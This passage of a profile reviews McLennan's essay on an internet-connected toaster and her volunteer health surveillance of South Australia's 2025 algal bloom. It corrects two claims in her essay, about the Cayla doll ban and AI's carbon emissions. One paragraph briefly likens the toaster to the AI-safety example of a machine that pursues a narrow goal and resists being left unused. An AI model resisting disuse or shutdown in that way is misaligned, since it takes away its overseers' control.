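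Following the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, McLennan treats AI as a collection of building blocks and asks about the weaknesses of four of them. She begins with infrastructure, which is everything needed to build, run and dispose of the toaster, from silicon chips to power lines. Existing fire standards may not cover the toaster's code, so she asks who checks that the software will not start a fire. She also asks whether a supply chain would be safer without small suppliers, which are often considered weak points. A colleague once told her that a cyber policy based on evidence would fund ecological design instead of catching attackers. McLennan says this is because animals such as squirrels in the United States and cockatoos in Australia do more damage to critical infrastructure each year than malicious people do. She gives no figures, but if she is right, some of the money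 now spent on chasing attackers would do more good protecting cables from animals.

Her questions about data start with the examples used to train the toaster to recognise bread, since a gap in them could lead it to heat something else. She then asks who receives the data the toaster collects, since a health insurer might like to know how much toast a customer eats.

McLennan asks what limits the toaster's owner can set on machine learning, the part of the software that adapts from experience. May the toaster send itself anywhere, or only to some places? Could it steer people towards wholemeal bread if its makers added health to its goals? She also asks which measurements show whether it is meeting its goal. Rebaudengo's trial provides a good answer, although McLennan does not use it. Some offices held parties to get more toast made, and others cheated by making several fake toasts in a row,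 which raised the toaster's measure of success without anyone eating more toast.

The plainest problem is that crumbs can interfere with a toaster's sensors, which may make it act unpredictably. McLennan reports that something similar happened at Australia's largest autonomous mines, where red dust clogged the trucks' sensors and the trucks had trouble interpreting puddles and tumbleweeds. Sensors can also pick up more than their makers intended. For example, disturbances in a wifi signal can show what is behind a wall. It is also unclear whether anyone has stolen Brad, the toaster, if it leaves the house by courier.

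McLennan draws three principles from the example. Designers should state a system's purpose and the kind of future they are building with it. They should look for feedback, because a measure that improves one kind of security can weaken another elsewhere in the same system. And they should "de-centre the metal", giving people and the environment equal standing with the technology. She argues that whoever steers a system is part of it and has to live with the results, like a helmsman aboard a ship.

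### The doll and the carbon claim

Two of the essay's factual claims do not match the public record. McLennan writes that Australians celebrated an AI-enabled doll called Kayla as an educational toy, while Germany banned it as a national security risk because servers abroad processed children's speech. She uses the contrast to show that security means different things in different countries.

Germany did ban the doll, called Cayla. But the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), the German network regulator, gave children's privacy as its reason and did not mention national security or foreign servers. It warned that the doll could record and transmit conversations without parents' knowledge, and that anyone nearby could listen in if the maker had not secured the wireless link. The regulator also called the doll a de facto "espionage device" (Conradis, 2017, *Regulator tells parents to destroy 'spy' doll*),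 which may explain McLennan's wording.

The real case is more useful to a designer than her version. German law prohibits devices that pass for something else and are particularly suited to secretly recording private speech. An engineer can apply that test to a toaster with a hidden microphone, wherever its servers are. The real case also weakens the cultural contrast, since the two countries may have differed more in their laws than in their ideas of security.

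McLennan greatly overstated AI's carbon emissions when she wrote, without naming a source, that recent estimates would make AI the world's fifth largest carbon emitter if it were a nation. Japan, usually ranked fifth, emits about 1,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In *AI and climate change*, the International Energy Agency attributes about 180 million tonnes to the electricity used by all data centres, roughly 0.5% of global emissions from burning fuel.

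AI accounts for only part of that. In *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025), the data scientist Alex de Vries-Gao estimated AI's emissions in 2025 at between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes. McLennan was writing before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the boom that followed, so the figure was presumably lower then. Growth will not make the claim true soon, either. A United Nations University report, covered in WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers*, put data centres' emissions at 189 million tonnes in 2025 and predicted that their pollution would double in four years. That would still be well under half of Japan's total.

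She may have been repeating a garbled version of an older claim. In 2012 Greenpeace said that if the cloud were a country, it would rank fifth in the world for electricity demand. That claim was about cloud computing in general, and about electricity rather than carbon.

McLennan's link between data and climate holds, because storing data adds to emissions. But the size of the figure affects what people decide to fix first, and a designer who believed it might worry about the toaster's carbon emissions before its fire risk.

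### What a designer or regulator gains

McLennan's questions would help a design team notice problems outside its expertise. A software engineer checking Brad for security would probably look at passwords and updates, and might never think of crumbs, couriers or the fire code. Regulators could use the same questions to find gaps between agencies, because a toaster like Brad that listens, orders groceries and leaves home involves privacy, consumer, fire and property law.

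But the essay offers no way to rank the problems found with its questions. Safety engineers commonly estimate how likely each hazard is and how much harm it would do, then deal with the worst first. McLennan estimates neither. Crumbs will get into nearly every toaster and few toasters will ever reveal who is behind a wall, but she doesn't say which problem deserves more money. She also reports no trial of whether teams using her questions find more faults than teams using an ordinary checklist.

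She could defend her approach on two grounds, but both are reasons to score a risk separately for each group it affects, which a designer could do without giving up measurement. First, she argues that security differs between people and cultures, and asks who gets to be secure. A single score for "data leak" would hide that an insurer gains from the leak and the owner loses. Second, her Nauru research gave her reason to distrust researchers who measure first and ask later.

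The essay also gives no rule for when to stop asking questions. Questions about a toaster lead to its suppliers, then the power grid, then the cockatoos. Bell told Gibb that leaders should ask where a system's edges are and where they can intervene. The essay would be more practical if McLennan had put those questions to Brad. For example, the manufacturer can shield a sensor from crumbs but can do little about the grid.

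Brad also resembles an example from AI safety research, a machine that pursues a narrow goal and resists being left unused. McLennan appears to have published nothing on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced systems pursue the goals people intend, or on catastrophic risk from AI. Bell has been dismissive of such risk, telling Gibb that fears of killer robots come from science fiction. Another colleague, Katherine Daniell, co-wrote a 2026 conference paper analysing OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models.

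### Public talks since 2024

McLennan's more recent statements on AI come mostly from talks and panels, recorded mainly in other people's summaries. In October 2024 she and Meares gave a talk at SXSW Sydney, a technology and arts festival, using an old slide projector. Mediaweek's *SXSW Blog Day 2* reported that they began with *Cybernetic Serendipity*, a 1968 London exhibition of computer art, and argued that such work prepared the way for today's generative AI. They urged the audience to see technology as a connector, not a replacement for human ingenuity. The history supports the first point better than the second, because artists in 1968 chose to experiment with computers, while an illustrator today may lose commissions to an image generator without having chosen to use one.

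The talk was apparently repeated in London the following year. SXSW London's *Creativity, Cybernetics and Computers* (2025) advertised a session with the same title for 5 June. The listing does not include speakers, but McLennan was on SXSW London's program in the same track, as was Meares.

That year she also joined a panel on future jobs at the Vogue Codes Summit, an event promoting technology careers for women, with speakers from Nasdaq and the Commonwealth Bank. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Jobs of the Future Panel at the 2025 Vogue Codes Summit*, the panel agreed that many future jobs will need technical expertise, but that technology also depends on designers, accountants, lawyers, transport workers and many others. In the School's paraphrase, McLennan said that people are already building the future and that everyone has a part in it. This is more reassuring than what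 she wrote in 2018, when she complained that very few people had a role.

In October 2025 she ran a brainstorming session at SXSW Sydney on using AI at work. The leading teams proposed ideas for startup investment, safe deployment of technology, and AI agents that repair their own faults, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Insights from our time at SXSW Sydney 2025* (2025). She also recorded a podcast there on women's health, in which she and the host asked whether to correct biased medical data or collect new data to fill the gaps. They warned that collecting health data can have unintended consequences. Their discussion was a more practical version of the 2021 argument because it weighed the harm of missing data against the harm of gathering more.

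AI is now a small part of her stated research. The ANU School of Cybernetics' current supervisor list gives her main interests as chronic health, food, gender, medical technology, chronic disasters and the South Australian algal bloom.

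## Present position, chronic health and the algal bloom

McLennan works for the ANU in Canberra but is based in Adelaide, where she holds most of her other positions. In September 2026 the ANU School of Cybernetics still listed her as an associate professor with limited room for new doctoral students. The School is part of the ANU's College of Systems and Society, which the General Sir John Monash Foundation lists as her workplace.

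She also holds a secondary post at Adelaide University as an adjunct associate professor. She teaches in the medical school and co-supervises graduate research, according to Adelaide University's *APrf Amy McLennan*. One doctoral project, listed for 2026, concerns women in Satkhira, a coastal district of Bangladesh, who have had hysterectomies. The project's title attributes the operations to salinity.

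Her seat on the board of Cancer Council SA, a South Australian cancer charity, is harder to confirm. The ANU and St Cross College both list her as a board member, but Cancer Council SA's *Our Board* page listed nine directors at the end of May 2026, and McLennan was not among them. She may have joined after May, or left earlier, in which case the university pages are out of date.

McLennan also has looser ties to Oxford. The Oxford School of Anthropology's page *Research Affiliate* dates her affiliation to 2007, when she began her master's degree, and the Monash foundation calls her an International Fellow of Ulijaszek's obesity unit. The Oxford page still gives her earlier ANU title, so it is not a reliable guide to her current work.

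### Chronic health

"Chronic health", the first of McLennan's current research interests, covers more than the NCDs she studied for her doctorate. Her Adelaide profile includes post-viral conditions, which persist after an infection, as long COVID does. Her Oxford page adds chronic inflammation and endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the lining of the uterus grows elsewhere in the body. The label "non-communicable" would exclude post-viral illness because it starts with an infection people catch from each other, but patients may have to manage it for years, as they do diabetes.

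McLennan's methods have changed less than her subjects. Her listed methods still include life histories and participant observation, which she used in Nauru. She has added techniques from design work, such as journey mapping, in which researchers chart each step a person goes through, for example from first symptom to diagnosis.

In 2025 McLennan was setting up a "chronic health research cluster" at the ANU to bring several disciplines together on long-term illness, according to her speaker profile for SXSW London. The profile lists no members, funding or studies. The School's supervisor list from more than a year later does not mention the cluster, so it may not have got beyond planning. Her work on the algal bloom, which she does with volunteers outside the university, has produced more so far.

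### The bloom

A harmful algal bloom is a rapid growth of microscopic algae that kills sea life or harms people. On 18 March 2025, South Australia's environment regulator said it had received reports of dead fish and seahorses on two beaches south of Adelaide. A week later it named the alga *Karenia mikimotoi* as the cause, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Timeline of the Harmful Algal Bloom*.

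The main cause was a related species, *Karenia cristata*, which researchers found in 90% of their samples. Xinhua's *Australian study reveals extreme toxicity of rare microalgae in major bloom* (2026) reports that it killed tiny drifting animals in laboratory tests at five cells per millilitre. Off Adelaide in August and September 2025, concentrations routinely passed 1,000 cells per millilitre, 200 times that level.

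*K. cristata* produces brevetoxins, nerve poisons that wind and surf can carry ashore in spray. *Harmful Algal Bloom Symposium* (2026), the state research institute SARDI's summary of a two-day scientific meeting, reports a toll of about one million marine animals along more than 30% of the state's coast. By June 2026 the bloom had peaked, but harmful pockets remained, according to Mongabay's *A year on, Australia’s biggest harmful algal bloom continues to wreak havoc* (2026).

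### Why volunteers started collecting health reports

McLennan and her colleagues launched a website called Bloomin' Algae on 24 November 2025, eight months into the bloom. She explained their reasons in InDaily's *SA experts launch own human health research over harmful algal bloom* (2025). The group had found figures on tourism and usable proxies for the damage to businesses and ecosystems, but there was "a real gap around health data and health impact". Many people described sore throats or breathing trouble, but there was no systematic way to collect their accounts, so nobody could tell how common the problems were or whether they followed a pattern.

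Chris Lease, head of health protection at the state health department, SA Health, told InDaily that the first reports of irritated eyes and skin, coughing and shortness of breath came from surfers in March. Lease had felt the effects at a beach in April, and they stopped on leaving. But Lease knew of no related visits to emergency departments. Hospital records would miss most mild illness, because people who recover at home don't appear in them. The website had a portal where people could report their own symptoms and their pets'.

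The members were volunteers and were not part of any university or government project. *The algal bloom SA never wanted* (Keenihan, 2026) lists disaster risk, water governance, epidemiology and microbiology among their areas of expertise. One member, the retired anatomy professor Ian Gibbins, had sore eyes after windsurfing in March 2025 and realised why only when surfers reported the same symptom the next day. McLennan told Keenihan that anthropology was useful for bringing different kinds of experts together.

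The portal was one of seven projects. Volunteers were also compiling a downloadable timeline of the bloom, studying how places such as Florida and China forecast algal blooms, and building a tool for rapid impact assessments. In February 2026 they met in Adelaide for a week-long "launch sprint" to speed up the work.

By June 2026 McLennan was presenting the results under another name, The Algal Bloom Shed. The two names almost certainly refer to the same group, because the Shed's symptom data begin on 24 November 2025, the day the Bloomin' Algae site opened, and the June meeting's participant list gives the Bloomin' Algae web address as her affiliation. The Shed's members now include a filmmaker, an accountant, a climate finance lawyer and school students.

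### The 261 reports

McLennan and Jacqueline Stephens, an epidemiologist at Flinders University, presented the portal's first results on 3 June 2026. People submitted 261 reports about themselves or their pets between 24 November 2025 and 23 February 2026 (Stephens and McLennan, 2026, *Public Health Impacts of the HAB*), an average of fewer than three a day. The slides do not give separate figures for humans and animals.

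According to SARDI, scratchy throats and lethargy were typical symptoms, women aged 30 to 70 reported most often, and one in three respondents had sought medical attention. SARDI cautions that respondents chose to take part, so the portal could not replace a survey of the whole population.

Stephens and McLennan gave two caveats. People heard about the portal only by word of mouth, and ethics requirements limited the design of the questionnaire. The slides don't identify the questions the group had to leave out.

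The first caveat matters because the group can't calculate a rate of illness without knowing how many people were near the bloom and stayed well, and few of those people have any reason to fill in a form. Word of mouth also travels within circles of friends. Middle-aged women may have had more symptoms than men, or they may just have been more likely to hear about the portal and use it. The figure for medical attention is probably higher than it would be among everyone exposed, because people ill enough to see a doctor are also more likely to file a report.

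The reports are harder to interpret because the portal opened after the worst of the bloom off Adelaide. By then, 19 of 21 monitored city beach sites had little or no *Karenia*, though levels remained very high in some places, such as Emu Bay on Kangaroo Island, with 940,000 cells per litre. SARDI says the portal tracks symptoms in real time, but the presenters asked what "other retrospective data" they could obtain, which suggests that some people were describing earlier illness from memory.

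The reports also cannot show that algae caused the symptoms. Colds, hay fever and salt water also cause sore throats or stinging eyes, and the portal had no comparison group from a coast without a bloom. People who already blame the sea for a cough are more likely to report it.

The reports are more useful for finding symptoms worth investigating. SA Health lists effects of beach exposure on the eyes, airways and skin, but not lethargy. Fatigue is, however, a known symptom of eating shellfish contaminated with brevetoxins. Inhaled toxin may also make people tired, or those who reported lethargy may have been worried, sleeping badly or ill with a virus. A clinic could test the first possibility, which it might not have considered without the portal.

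### SA Health's evidence

David Cunliffe, SA Health's principal water quality adviser, spoke at the same symposium. According to Cunliffe in *Health Impacts*, hospitals and primary care providers had seen "little evidence of presentations associated with the bloom". This can be true even though the Shed found that a third of respondents sought medical attention. If that finding covers the first 261 reports, at most 87 people sought attention in three months. So few patients, spread across the state's clinics, could easily go unnoticed, especially if doctors recorded a cough without asking whether the patient had been to the beach.

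SA Health was then reviewing visits to hospitals and emergency departments in affected areas. It planned to compare periods with and without the bloom, and to examine cell counts, wind, sea conditions and particles in the air. The review is a much better test of cause than the portal. If breathing problems rose on days when the wind blew ashore from a dense bloom, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. But the review will miss people who stayed at home or saw a family doctor, so a finding of no increase would not rule out widespread mild illness.

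The department was also developing a symptom notification system with Surf Life Saving SA, which runs beach patrols. They were testing it at city beaches while no bloom was present, to find out whether people reported symptoms anyway. Suppose 5% of swimmers have sore eyes on an ordinary day and 20% do during a bloom. The difference of 15 points would be a rough estimate of the bloom's effect. The Shed cannot make this estimate because it has no data from ordinary days.

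Neither project had established whether repeated exposure does lasting harm, the question closest to McLennan's interest in chronic health. Surf Life Saving SA's *First Aid Response* advises that symptoms usually pass within hours and that there is no credible evidence of long-term effects in otherwise healthy people. Lease had pointed to Florida, where blooms had not caused long-term illness.

Florida's experience is reassuring but may not fully apply to this bloom. Before 2025, scientists had recorded *K. cristata* only off South Africa and Canada. Cunliffe's list of open questions included whether different mixtures of *Karenia* species have the same effects. Gibbins thought it was too soon to say.

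Officials and volunteers agreed more readily about mental health, which both McLennan and Lease named as a major effect in November 2025. The best figures come from a separate study by Brianna Le Busque and colleagues. In InDaily's *‘Beyond distressing’* (2026), Le Busque said that almost 70% of the people they surveyed essentially could not stop thinking about the bloom in the previous two weeks. Some had not realised how much a daily walk on the beach mattered to them until they gave it up. The study covered only one point in time, and the researchers were collecting more data to follow the effects.

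### The national survey

The Shed's other dataset is a nationally representative survey of 1,031 Australian residents from December 2025. It includes people with no particular interest in algae, which avoids the portal's worst problem. Stephens and McLennan reported that few respondents understood harmful algal blooms and that many expected governments to act. Information about blooms prompted concern and changes in behaviour, so they concluded that warnings could help people protect themselves in time.

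The slides give no percentages or question wording. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, small enough for broad statements about the country. But South Australians make up about 7% of Australia's population, so a proportional sample would include only about 70 of them, and fewer from the affected coast. The result on behaviour also depends on what the survey asked, since someone who says they would avoid foamy water may still swim on a hot day.

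### Plans for a better tool

Stephens and McLennan proposed to replace the portal with a more detailed system of "participatory surveillance", in which members of the public regularly supply health information. They suggested reaching more people through an app, posters, schools, local businesses and official government channels. They also wanted to link the tool to Surf Life Saving SA's forms and to look for further evidence in clinical records, social media and reports from vets.

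Wider publicity would make the Shed less dependent on its members' friends, but people would still choose whether to respond. The group could reduce this self-selection by recruiting volunteers before the next bloom and asking them the same questions every week, including weeks when they felt well. It would then know how many people it was following and how often they were ill without a bloom. Pet reports might also help, because news about toxic algae wouldn't affect a pet's symptoms, although it could affect what the owner reports.

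The symposium's recommendations were similar to these plans and included systematic community surveys and real-time symptom notification, developed with community organisations, doctors and vets. Money was a more immediate obstacle for the Shed. The state and federal governments had committed $162.5 million to the bloom response, including $3.2 million for a new research office with seven additional specialists. The Shed was still looking for research funding and working out whether it could pay for a research assistant.
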